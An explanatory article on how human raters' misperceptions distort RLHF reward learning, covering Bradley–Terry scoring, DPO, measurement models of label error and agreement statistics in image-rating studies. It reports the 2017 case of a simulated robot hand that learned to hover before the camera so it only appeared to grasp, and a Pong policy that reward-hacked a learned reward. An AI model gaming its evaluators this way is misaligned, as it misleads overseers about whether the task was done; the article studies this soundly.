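# Reward learning when human raters misperceive the input

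## How human comparisons become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers show a person, called a rater, two outputs, ask which is better, and train the system to produce more of what raters choose. Raters can only judge what they think they see, and sometimes they overlook a small object or misjudge a distance. This is misperception, a false belief about a checkable fact in the input. When it happens, training rewards the system based on something the input doesn't show.

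An early case dates from June 2017, when OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published the version of the method that later work built on. In one task, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object, and raters watched short clips and picked the better one. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot instead held its hand between the camera and the object, so that it "only appeared to be grasping ...". Raters mistook this for a grasp and chose those clips, so training reinforced the behaviour.

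Raters saw the scene from a single camera viewpoint, as *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes in a recent retelling. The trick depended on this because an image from one viewpoint carries little information about depth, so a hand hovering in front of a ball can look much like a hand closed around it. The exact positions of the hand and ball in the simulator determined whether the hand was holding the ball, but the raters had no access to them.

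OpenAI drew thick white lines into the scene to make it easy for raters to estimate depth, and left the learning algorithm unchanged. It reported that this addressed the problem, but published no figures on how many raters the hovering hand had misled or how often the robot actually grasped the object afterwards. The case appears in the announcement but not in the accompanying research paper. It is good evidence that raters' misperceptions can shape what a system learns, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

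### The training loop

Nothing in the training process requires the robot to intend to fool anyone, but later accounts tend to describe the robot as a deceiver. For example, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) write in *Specification gaming* that the agent "learned to fool the human evaluator".

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the research paper behind the announcement, describes three processes that run in parallel. In one, a policy (the model that chooses the robot's actions) acts in the simulator, starting more or less at random. In another, the software cuts two clips of one to two seconds from the policy's behaviour and sends them to a rater. The two clips and the rater's answer form a preference pair. The third process fits a reward model, a neural network that scores any stretch of behaviour, to all the answers collected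 so far, adjusting it until its scores predict which clip raters choose. The policy then trains by trial and error to get high scores from the reward model, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

OpenAI did not publish the history of the grasping run, but we can infer a likely one from the training loop. Among the early random movements, the hand sometimes drifts in front of the ball. A rater sees what looks like the start of a grasp and picks that clip. The reward model learns to score such positions higher, so the policy visits them more often and they appear in more of the later clips. Hovering in front of the ball doesn't take the fine motor control that grasping it does, so if both earn the same approval, a policy learning by trial and error will probably find hovering first.

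The rater sees two clips and four buttons, for left, right, a tie and "can't tell", as shown in DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017). The paid contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments took three to five seconds per answer on average. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left "can't tell" answers out of the data. The "can't tell" button is a safeguard only when raters know they are unsure, and a rater who mistakenly believes they saw a grasp has no reason to press it.

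A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour of one person's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand and got a less elegant result. Leike and colleagues put the share of behaviour that a person has to review at around 0.1%. The method's main attraction is that it needs so little human review, but this also means that a judgement about one clip sets the reward for a great deal of behaviour that nobody watches.

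The same project produced a similar-looking failure with a different cause. When the researchers stopped collecting feedback early in training on the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to hit the ball back and forth endlessly without trying to score. Leike and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means obtaining a high score from a learned reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The reward model had overestimated the reward in situations that no rater had judged. Fresh comparisons correct that kind of error, which is why Christiano and colleagues recommend collecting feedback throughout training. With the robot hand, fresh comparisons from the same camera would have made things worse, because the reward model was correctly predicting the judgments of raters who misperceived the scene. Krakovna and colleagues suggest additional feedback to correct a policy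 that exploits an inaccurate reward model, but this works only if that feedback is accurate.

Christiano and colleagues recognised that raters cannot judge behaviour that a video does not show. The standard versions of their robotics tasks penalise large torques (strong twisting forces at the joints). Torques are not directly visible in a video, so the researchers removed the penalty before comparing human feedback with the built-in reward. They also told contractors to judge only events they saw in the clip. This instruction discourages guessing, but it does not help when a rater mistakenly believes they saw a grasp.

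### From choices to scores

Raters give choices, and the policy needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. If the reward model gives output A the score $r_A$ and output B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

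When two clips have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters choose each one 50% of the time. Suppose the clip of the hovering hand scores 1 point higher than a clip in which the hand lies idle beside the ball. The formula then predicts that raters choose the hovering hand about 73% of the time, since $1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 1/1.37 \approx 0.73$. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to calculate the odds that one beats the other.

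The reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between two outputs' scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, as Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model therefore has no fixed zero and no independent standard for a good grasp. Its scores only rank outputs and show how far apart they are, and the ranking comes from raters' choices.

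Fitting the reward model uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from raters' choices. For each preference pair, the training software computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. It then adjusts the model to minimize the total penalty. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the hovering hand and 1.31 if the rater chose the idle one. Training widens the gap between the two scores each time a rater chooses the hovering hand and narrows it each time a rater chooses the idle one. If 73 raters in 100 choose the hovering hand, the gap settles at about 1, whatever the reason for their choice.

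From 2019 on, researchers applied this method to language models, and ChatGPT made it widely known. Raters now compare written answers instead of clips, and the reward model is usually itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Because the policy starts out as a capable model rather than as random motion, developers subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. The penalty limits how far the policy can change to raise its score, but it does not distinguish scores that reflect raters' sound judgments from scores that reflect their mistakes.

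Some developers skip the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to do this, called direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses the same preference pairs and the same Bradley–Terry formula, but scores an output by how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting model does. Training directly raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, with no trial-and-error stage, so a mistaken label acts on the policy itself.

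RLHF is now one part of a longer sequence of training stages. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correct answers directly. They still use human comparisons for qualities that are hard to score automatically. These comparisons can also involve images. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert shows an interface in which users pick their favourite from several generated images. Raters may answer on a graded scale, with or without ties, but almost everyone reduces the answer to one chosen output and one rejected output before training.

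### Four steps from input to label

That reduction hides how much happens before a label exists. A rater's act has four parts:

1. **The input:** the clips, images or texts on the screen.
2. **What the rater takes the input to show:** a belief about the facts.
3. **The judgement of value:** which of the two, so understood, is better.
4. **The recorded label:** the button press that enters the data.

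In the robot hand example, the rater's only error was believing that the hand was holding the ball. The input accurately showed the scene from one camera. The rater was right that a robot holding the ball is doing better at the task, and the label matched what the rater meant to say.

The standard formula does not account for that error. It calculates the probability of a label directly from the scores of two outputs, and it treats the label as evidence about the value of the outputs themselves. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) cite the robot hand as an instance of raters misinterpreting what they saw, and observe that earlier theoretical analyses of RLHF assume raters fully observe what happened. Under that assumption, with unlimited comparisons from raters who choose as the formula describes, the learned scores match the true value of each course of events,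 up to an added constant. If raters instead judge from a partial view and the developers apply the formula unchanged, the learned score measures how good the events look to the rater. A policy that maximises this score can do worse on the actual task and still count as optimal. Lang and colleagues add the missing step as a belief model, an explicit account of what a rater believes happened after seeing a given observation.

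The 2017 method made one allowance for human error. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. The predicted probability of a choice therefore never rises above 95%, however large the gap in scores. This is a reasonable way to handle accidental key presses, but it does not describe the raters who watched the robot hand. Random answers are equally likely to favour either clip, whereas the camera angle biased raters towards the hovering hand whenever it appeared.

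The same gap is easier to examine in a still image. Suppose a photograph shows five boats in a harbour, one of them half hidden behind another. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, has produced two captions that are identical except that one mentions five boats and the other four. The rater counts four boats and chooses the caption with four. The rater wants accurate captions, and the choice is right given that count. But the resulting preference pair marks the false caption as the better one, and training on it raises that caption's score relative to the true one. The damage depends on how many other raters overlook the same boat.

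Nothing in the stored record marks the pair as a mistake. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, as in choosing between two poems. The harbour photograph does have a right answer, since anyone who looks closely enough can count five boats. But its label has the same format as a preference between poems, and the reward model treats both as what people want.

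The two cases differ in where the misleading view comes from. The robot's policy controlled the hand, so training could steer the hand towards whatever position looked most like a grasp. The captioning model has no control over the photograph, and the boat was half hidden before training began. But the model can learn from the rater to report the number of boats a person is likely to notice.

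## Misperception, ambiguity, taste and carelessness

Suppose the two captions for the harbour photograph also differ in style, and four raters all choose the one with the wrong number of boats. One rater overlooked the half-hidden boat, which is misperception. One counted five boats correctly but preferred the wording of the inaccurate caption, which is taste. One wasn't paying attention and pressed the wrong key, which is carelessness. The last saw a murkier copy of the photograph, in which the fifth boat could equally be a shadow. That copy is ambiguous, meaning it supports more than one reading even after careful viewing.

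Misperception, ambiguity, taste and carelessness can produce identical labels, but they call for different responses. A larger image might correct a misperception. Differences in taste need no correction if developers want to know which style people like. Developers can catch carelessness by checking raters' work, but checking won't settle what a murky image shows. Confusing these causes can also harm raters. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites earlier research in which project managers treated all disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of raters. Disagreement on that scale more likely means that the instructions are unclear or the data don't contain the answer.

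### Four tests

Four questions help to tell the cases apart:

| | Is there a checkable fact? | Does a second look change the answer? | Do other raters make the same mistake? | Does the same rater repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misperception** | Yes | Often, if the look is closer or the rater has better tools | Often, if the input invites it | Usually |
| **Ambiguous input** | Not in the input itself | Sometimes, from one valid reading to another | Others may share the reading, but it isn't a mistake | Sometimes |
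| **Taste** | No | Rarely | Others may share the taste, but it isn't a mistake | Usually |
| **Carelessness** | Usually | Yes | Only by chance | Only by chance |

The most important test is whether there is a checkable fact, because without one the rater can't be mistaken and the other tests don't apply. The fact has to come from a source other than the rater's impression, such as a sharper copy of the photograph or the simulator's record of the robot hand's position.

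Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built *VariErr NLI*, a text dataset for which raters took a second look at the reasons for their labels. Four raters decided whether one sentence followed from another, for 500 pairs of sentences, and explained each label. In a later round, they judged whether the explanations, including their own, made sense. The researchers count a label as an error if the reason for it is invalid, and as legitimate variation if raters chose different labels for valid reasons. In a version for images, raters counting boats could point to each one they counted.

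Comparing raters separates shared errors from independent ones, but it cannot show that a label is right. If all the raters overlook the same boat, they will agree perfectly on the wrong count. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects and found that most tried to reach high agreement, even though several acknowledged that agreement does not imply correctness.

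Asking the same rater again helps to identify carelessness. A rater who missed a boat because it was half hidden will probably miss it again next week. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) similarly separates systematic disagreement from random disagreement, which has temporary causes such as fatigue or brief inattention. Researchers rarely check whether raters repeat their answers. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported this check.

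In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people scored how certain they were about the events shown in ambiguous pictures, and some scored the same pictures again months later. The correlation between a person's earlier and later scores was 0.788, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between different people's scores was about 0.67. People therefore have partly stable views of ambiguous pictures, but some of the difference between two raters comes from variation in each rater's own scores over time.

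Existing lists of reasons for bad labels have no category that fits well when a rater follows the instructions, looks carefully and still misperceives the input. Harvey and colleagues name five reasons: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the rater's identity. They define error as the rater not following the instructions, and ambiguity as the instructions being unclear. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement in language tasks, describes an earlier scheme with four reasons: sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity.

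### A measurement model of labels

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a form of measurement, as psychologists treat test scores. They write the label that rater $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ as a sum:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

- $\mu_j$ is the **true label** of the item. For the harbour photograph it is 5.
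- $\beta_j$ is the **item's difficulty**, an error that comes from the item itself. Chew and colleagues mention poor resolution, clutter and objects that block the view of others. If the hidden boat makes people count one too few, this term is −1.
- $\rho_i$ is the **rater's stable tendency**. In one of their examples, a rater with medical expertise correctly labels a claim about vitamin D on both occasions, and another rater gets it wrong both times. In the harbour, a rater who always counts buoys as boats would have a positive value.
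- $\sigma_{ijt}$ is **momentary fluctuation**, such as a slip by a tired rater who would answer correctly tomorrow.

Error shared by all raters belongs in the item term, $\beta_j$, because that term depends on the photograph and not on who is looking or when. If raters' tendencies and fluctuations balance out across a large group, the average count is 5 − 1 = 4.

When the label is a choice between two captions rather than a number, Chew and colleagues treat the sum as a score for how likely the rater is to answer correctly. An S-shaped curve, like the one in the Bradley–Terry model, turns the score into a probability. Suppose a typical rater scores 2 on a clear photograph, which gives an 88% chance of choosing the correct caption. If the hidden boat lowers the score by 3, the chance falls to 27%, and most raters choose the false caption.

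The basic model assumes one truth for everyone. For questions of taste or interpretation, Chew and colleagues give each rater a separate truth, $\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is the rater's stable departure from the common view. Taste belongs in this term. Carelessness belongs in the fluctuation, or in the rater's tendency if it is habitual. A misperception that only one rater is prone to, such as one caused by colour blindness, also belongs in the rater's tendency.

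The item term covers both ambiguity and difficulty, so a large value could mean either that the picture was unclear or that raters misread a clear one. Labels alone also can't separate the item term from the true label, because both are the same for every rater, so separating them requires an outside check. For example, if every rater reports four boats in a harbour, the labels fit four boats with no error and five boats with a shared error of −1 equally well.

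Chew and colleagues tested the model on the VariErr data, so their evidence concerns sentences, not images. They had no outside check, and treated the label whose explanations the raters most often accepted as the true one. If all four raters had misread a sentence in the same way and accepted each other's explanations, the analysis would have counted their label as correct.

Measured against this consensus, errors varied more between items (standard deviation 0.74 on the model's scale) than between raters (0.30). The pattern reversed when the researchers counted a label as wrong only if the rater later rejected their own explanation, with standard deviations of 1.19 between raters and 0.05 between items. They conclude that disagreement on this task comes more from stable differences between people than from difficult items. The data provide little evidence about momentary fluctuation, because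 the two "occasions" in the analysis were two ways of scoring a single label. Results might be quite different for a task with one right answer, such as counting boats.

### Why people answer the same visual question differently

Research on visual question answering, in which people or models answer questions about pictures, comes closer to the harbour case. Gurari and Grauman (2016), in *Visual Question*, examined 459,861 questions about photographs and clip-art scenes, each with answers from ten people. They illustrate eight reasons why answers differ, which are a need for expertise, human mistakes, an ambiguous question, ambiguous visual content, insufficient visual evidence, a subjective question, synonyms, and different levels of detail. They don't report how common each reason is, but they do report agreement on counting questions. All ten people agreed on 65% of these questions for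 clip-art scenes and only 35% for photographs. Gurari and Grauman suspect that counting is easier in simple pictures with few objects. Overlooked objects would produce this pattern, though the two sets of questions may also differ in other ways.

Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019), in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, measured how common each reason for disagreement is. They took about 45,000 questions on which ten people had not all given the same answer. Blind people asked two thirds of these about photographs they had taken, and sighted crowd workers wrote the rest to "stump a smart robot". Five other workers looked at each picture, question and set of answers, and ticked every reason that applied. The table counts a reason if at least two of the five ticked it.

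| Reason | How common | Is it perceptual? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous: picture and question have more than one valid reading | 81% | Partly, but often the question's wording is unclear |
| Different levels of detail ("plane", "Boeing") | 73% | No |
| Synonyms ("round", "circular") | 68% | No |
| Answer not visible in the picture | About 34% of blind people's questions, 22% of the others | No, people guess |
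| Low-quality image | 24% and 3% | Yes |
| No proper question | About 18% and 15% | No |
| Difficult: needs expertise, special skill or much effort | About 3% and 12% | Partly: counting a field of sheep is, diagnosing a rash mostly isn't |
| Subjective | About 5% and 14% | No, this is taste |
| Spam: a poor answer to a simple question | 1% | No, this is mostly carelessness |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because most questions had several reasons, typically three. The figures for answers not visible, improper questions and subjective questions are estimates from the study's prediction test, where the score for random guessing roughly equals how common a reason is.

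Most of this disagreement is about language. *VQA Therapy* (Chen, Anjum and Gurari, 2023) supports this with a different method. For 5,825 questions with at least two valid answers, workers outlined the part of the picture that each answer referred to. The answers referred to different parts in only 15.7% of cases. On difficult questions, people tended to look at the same thing but disagree about what it was, for example by naming different species for the same bird.

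None of these figures measures misperception. Chen and colleagues removed answers that a worker had marked as incorrect, which would have included any misperceptions the workers had caught. Bhattacharya and colleagues have no category for an honest misreading of an easy picture, so workers would have had to label it as spam or "other". Their dataset also covers only questions on which people disagreed, so it excludes misperceptions that everyone shares. If ten people all overlook the same boat, their answers match and the question is left out.

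### Three hard cases

Suppose a photograph is so blurred that it could show four boats or five. Harvey and colleagues call this impossibility, because the data don't contain enough information to settle the label. A rater may still misperceive an ambiguous input like this one. If a sharp copy shows five boats, a rater who is convinced there are four holds a false belief about a checkable fact. If no sharp copy or other record exists, nobody can say whether that rater is wrong, and the best label is "can't tell". A rater who knows this but has to choose a number will guess, without holding a false belief.

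The robot hand clip was ambiguous, and the raters who saw a grasp in it misperceived it. Ambiguity is a property of the input, and it can cause misperception, which is a property of the rater's belief.

Raters use a "can't tell" option when they have one. Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, asked people whether labels such as "bird" or "physician" applied to images that volunteers had picked as likely to fool image classifiers. For 2,039 image-label pairs, "unsure" was the most common answer. Some of these images showed people in white coats who might have been physicians. Groups of raters can differ in how readily they choose this option. For one image, 92% of American raters said it showed a bird, while 86% of Indian raters were unsure.

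The duck–rabbit drawing has two valid readings, a duck facing one way and a rabbit facing the other, so a rater who prefers the caption "a duck" to "a rabbit", or the reverse, has made no mistake. Three of the tests can still give a misleading result here, because a second look may change the answer, other raters may favour the same animal, and a rater may see that animal every time. We can rule out misperception only because no fact favours one caption over the other. A rater would have misperceived the drawing if they took it for a teapot, or if they chose "this can only be a duck" as the more accurate caption because they never noticed the rabbit.

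**An illusion that the rater knows about.** In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in small fins, which point outwards on one line and inwards on the other. One line looks longer, even after the viewer has measured both. A rater who knows the illusion and answers "neither" when asked which line is longer has not misperceived anything, because the rater's belief is true. A rater who doesn't know it and picks the longer-looking line has made a shared error, which measuring the lines will correct but looking again won't.

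In an illusion, "Which line looks longer?" has a different right answer from "Which line is longer?", and both raters should name the same line when asked about appearance. If developers ask only which of two captions is better, one rater may judge the lengths and another the appearance, and they will choose opposite captions without either being wrong. Developers can't interpret the label unless they know which question the rater was answering, and the same applies when researchers score a model's answers to illusions.

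Wording also affects labels for ordinary photographs. Parrish and colleagues first asked raters whether a label applied to an image, and later asked other raters whether a machine had labelled the image correctly. Of about 8,300 image-label pairs, 36% moved between "clear yes", "clear no" and "no clear majority". Only 15 pairs moved between clear yes and clear no, so the new wording mostly changed how much raters agreed.

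### Unreliable labels without a misread input

Raters can see an input correctly and still give labels that are poor evidence of its quality. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often make up a preference during the task because they are asked for one. In a public dataset of ratings, they found 44 cases in which a rater scored identical chatbot exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to an exchange that would be hard to misread, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot greeted them and offered help.

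The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no preference, and that in 14 the rater had made up a preference on the spot from whatever seemed relevant. They attributed four to failures in carrying out the task, such as careless reading. These numbers cover only cases that the researchers had selected for inconsistency, and sorting them required judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that the raters weren't paying attention, because inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and varies with the wording and type of content. A rater may not repeat either a made-up preference or a careless error, but looking again can correct only the error, because a rater with no preference has no right answer to find.

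People show choice blindness when they fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for the alternative. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people compared pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices. On 200 occasions, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected under a heading that identified it as their choice. They missed 91% of these swaps, and some defended the rejected answer in detail. Participants who missed a swap were wrong about which answer they had chosen, not about what either answer said. The swap came after the choice, so it cannot have affected the original label.

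A rater who sees their earlier label during the second look may defend it whether or not it was right, so it is safer to hide the label and ask again. The result is also a reason for caution about explanations that raters write after choosing.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, define a rater state shift as a systematic, lasting change in a rater's emotions, attention or self-control caused by working conditions. They suggest that raters under strain, for example after long exposure to distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and reports no measurements of raters. As an illustration, if a fifth of labels came from such raters, and strain made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer, that answer's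 overall share would rise by 3 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this increase.

Raters who work under the same conditions could develop the same bias, which would then look like a shared error in the data. But a shared error depends on the input and would recur with fresh raters in another office, whereas a state shift depends on the working conditions. Strain could also cause misperception by making raters overlook more boats, but the preference for validating answers could arise even if every rater read every answer correctly.

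## How often raters disagree about images and clips

Misperception, ambiguity, taste and carelessness can all make raters label the same input differently. Researchers can count disagreements without knowing which label is right, so studies of image ratings usually report agreement instead of accuracy. To interpret an agreement figure, we need to know how much agreement would arise by chance, and whether the raters were judging what an image shows or how good it is.

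### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which different raters give the same label. Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *AnimalFarm*, asked image generators to redraw hateful scenes with cats, pigs and other characters in place of people. Five raters then marked the resulting 13,124 pictures as hateful or not, with at least two raters working independently on each picture. The first two labels matched for 96.0% of pictures. The published totals imply this breakdown:

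| First two labels | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both "hateful" | 12,239 | 93.3% |
| One of each | 521 | 4.0% |
| Both "not hateful" | 364 | 2.8% |

Most of this agreement could have come from luck. Of all the labels in the table, 95.24% were "hateful". Two raters who ignored the pictures and handed out labels at random in that proportion would both say "hateful" for 90.7% of pictures (0.9524 × 0.9524) and both say "not hateful" for another 0.2%. They would therefore agree on 90.9% of pictures without looking at any of them. The real raters gained about 5.1 of the 9.1 points that were left. Chance-corrected agreement is this fraction, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance:

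$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.9603 - 0.9094}{1 - 0.9094} \approx 0.56$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance. The common measures differ mainly in how they estimate chance:

- **Cohen's kappa** compares two raters and uses each rater's own label rates.
- **Fleiss' kappa** handles any fixed number of raters per item and pools their label rates.
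- **Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It copes with missing labels, and on a graded scale it can count a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one.

Chu and colleagues report an alpha of 0.562. Cohen's kappa would be 0.56 or 0.57, depending on which rater said "hateful" in the 521 cases where the two disagreed.

Alpha is much lower than raw agreement because one label is rare, and raw agreement mostly reflects the common one. Raters gave the label "not hateful" 1,249 times, and the other rater agreed in only 58% of those cases, compared with 98% for "hateful". If the two labels had been equally common, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 96% raw agreement would have given an alpha of 0.92.

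Applying the calculation to each of the study's three tasks shows how far apart the two measures can be:

| How the generator made the picture | Pictures | Both raters said "not hateful" | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a text prompt | 7,956 | 5 | 98.2% | 0.06 |
| By editing an image | 2,903 | 235 | 92.0% | 0.63 |
| Over a two-step conversation | 2,265 | 124 | 93.4% | 0.59 |

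Pictures made from text prompts have the highest raw agreement but an alpha near zero. Both raters found only five of these pictures harmless, so the data can hardly show whether they could tell a harmless picture from a hateful one. The low alpha therefore doesn't mean they did poor work. It is best to report both measures, along with how common each label was.

The raters disagreed mainly about what a picture meant, such as whether a colour or a piece of clothing was a hateful reference. They rarely disagreed when a picture contained an explicit prop such as a noose. Before labelling, they had studied the original scenes or the prompts, which probably raised agreement. People who saw the pictures without that context might miss more of the references.

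### Graded uncertainty about small images

Researchers can measure how much doubt an image causes if fifty people label it, whereas two raters can only agree or disagree. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, did this for 10,000 colour images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection for training image classifiers. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and each belongs to one of ten categories, such as cat, dog, ship or truck.

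To build the CIFAR-10H dataset, researchers recruited 2,571 people online. Each person sorted 200 images into ten categories, with no time limit. The dataset has 511,400 labels, or about 51 per image. The images' low resolution helped, because people make so few errors on sharp images of distinct objects that fifty labels per image would show little disagreement.

Even at this size, raters disagreed little about most images. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) recasts the task as yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image shows a cat, and reports unanimous answers for more than 80% of images. Ordinary labelling projects may see more disagreement, because Peterson and colleagues screened their raters. They showed raters an obvious image after every 20 trials and dropped the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) points out that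 such controls kept the error rate low.

Sometimes the most common answer differed from the dataset's own label. CIFAR-10 assigns exactly 1,000 of these images to each category, but *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) found between 981 and 1,015 per category by majority vote. At least 19 images from the category with 981 must have ended up in other categories. The real number could be higher, because any images added to that category would hide some of the losses.

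These 19 or more images may reflect shared errors, in which most raters misread the same picture. But some of the images may be ambiguous, since 32 by 32 pixels sometimes don't show enough detail to identify the object, or the original label may be wrong, since people assigned those labels too.

Raters in CIFAR-10H disagree about what the images show. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), which reuses the dataset, takes this disagreement to capture the inherent ambiguity or subjectivity of the correct label. But a split vote would look the same if some raters had overlooked a visible feature, such as the shape of an ear, that would have settled the question.

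Peterson and colleagues tested whether the split votes could improve training. Suppose 40 of 50 raters call an image a cat and 10 call it a dog. Developers would normally train a classifier to answer "cat" with full confidence. The researchers would instead train it to give 80% to "cat" and 20% to "dog". They compared the two approaches on eight neural network designs.

Training on the full distribution of answers raised average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images from 83.5% to 84.5%. Accuracy rose more on less familiar images, such as zebras that the network had to classify as "horse", from 49.4% to 51.4%. The average logarithmic penalty for giving the correct category a low probability, which is also used to fit reward models, fell from 0.7 to 0.5 on the CIFAR-10 images and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the less familiar ones. The networks became much less confident when wrong, but only slightly less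 confident when right.

The researchers also tried giving every cat image the same average split between categories. Networks trained this way predicted people's answers less well than networks trained on each image's own split, so the way people disagreed about each image carried useful information. In experiments on the harder images, *How many labelers do you have?* likewise found that adding raters helped more when training used all their labels than when it used only the majority vote.

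The same reasoning applies to preference pairs. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to every rater's answer makes the score gap reflect how divided the raters were, while fitting it to only the majority answer makes the gap much wider. But a model trained on every answer also learns the raters' errors in proportion to how many raters made them. If 40 of 50 raters mistake a dog for a cat, the classifier learns to give "cat" a probability of 80%.

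### Facts, errors and taste in generated images

Raters in recent studies of AI-generated images judge everything from plain facts to beauty. *NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) asked mostly about facts. It tested whether image generators follow prompts that rule something out, such as "a non-wooden bench". Three raters from a pool of 36 checked each of the 600 images, answering yes-or-no questions about whether each object was present and whether each description was correct.

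Fleiss' kappa was 0.73 for affirmative statements and 0.60 for negated ones. All three raters gave the same answer for 88% of affirmative statements and 70% of negated ones. Elfatairy and colleagues conclude that negation is harder for people too, but the comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Raters saw the full prompt but always answered a positive question, such as whether the bench was wooden. The affirmative group also appears to include questions about whether an object was present, which are probably easier than questions about material or position. Agreement may also be lower for negated statements because a generator told to avoid wood produces benches whose material is hard to identify.

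This disagreement is mainly about what the images show, although some of the relations, such as "near" and "far from", are matters of degree.

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) found that experts did not agree more about errors than about taste. Two groups of five professional designers ranked posters, logos and other designs from four image generators, and marked each design as having no hallucination, a minor one or a major one. A minor hallucination was an element that was related to the request but differed from what was intended, and a major one was unrelated to the request.

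Krippendorff's alpha for the designers' hallucination marks was 0.141 in one group and 0.165 in the other, slightly below the alpha of about 0.19 for their rankings. On more than half the images, the designers split only between "none" and "minor". Individual designers marked between 3% and 26% of images as having a major hallucination.

Zhu and colleagues attribute this range to designers applying different standards of severity. That explanation fits the vague boundary between "none" and "minor", but designers may also differ in how many errors they notice. A designer who marks "none" may have missed a changed detail, or seen it and decided that it didn't matter. Designers therefore disagree partly about what the image shows and partly about how much a departure from the request matters, and their marks don't separate the two.

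Large preference datasets combine even more questions in one label. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) describe HPDv3, a dataset of 1.17 million comparisons between images for the same prompt. For the comparisons they commissioned, 9 to 19 raters chose the better image by its beauty, its match to the prompt and its overall coherence. The label records only which image won, so it doesn't separate matters of taste, such as beauty, from matters of fact, such as whether the image contains the three dogs that the prompt asked for.

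Average agreement was 76.5% in HPDv3, compared with 59.9% in the earlier dataset HPDv2. If these figures are the share of rater pairs who agree, and chance agreement is 50%, the values corrected for chance are about 0.53 and 0.20. Part of the improvement may come from how the researchers chose their raters. Candidates had to give the accepted answer on at least 16 of 20 test pairs judged by professional artists. This kind of test removes careless people, but also people whose taste differs from the artists'. The images in HPDv3 also vary more in quality and include high-quality photographs, which probably makes many choices easier.

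How much raters agree depends on the form of the question, even when their disagreement is purely about value. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. The experts scored the paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. Agreement between their rankings, measured by Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the scores. One reason is that experts use the scale differently, so one may give a 3 and another a 4 to a painting they admire equally.

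Comparisons don't suit every task. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), representatives of three disability organisations judged how well generated images portrayed their communities. They struggled to compare images that failed in different ways, such as one that infantilised a disabled person and one that left out the disability, so the researchers asked for a score from 1 to 5 for each image instead.

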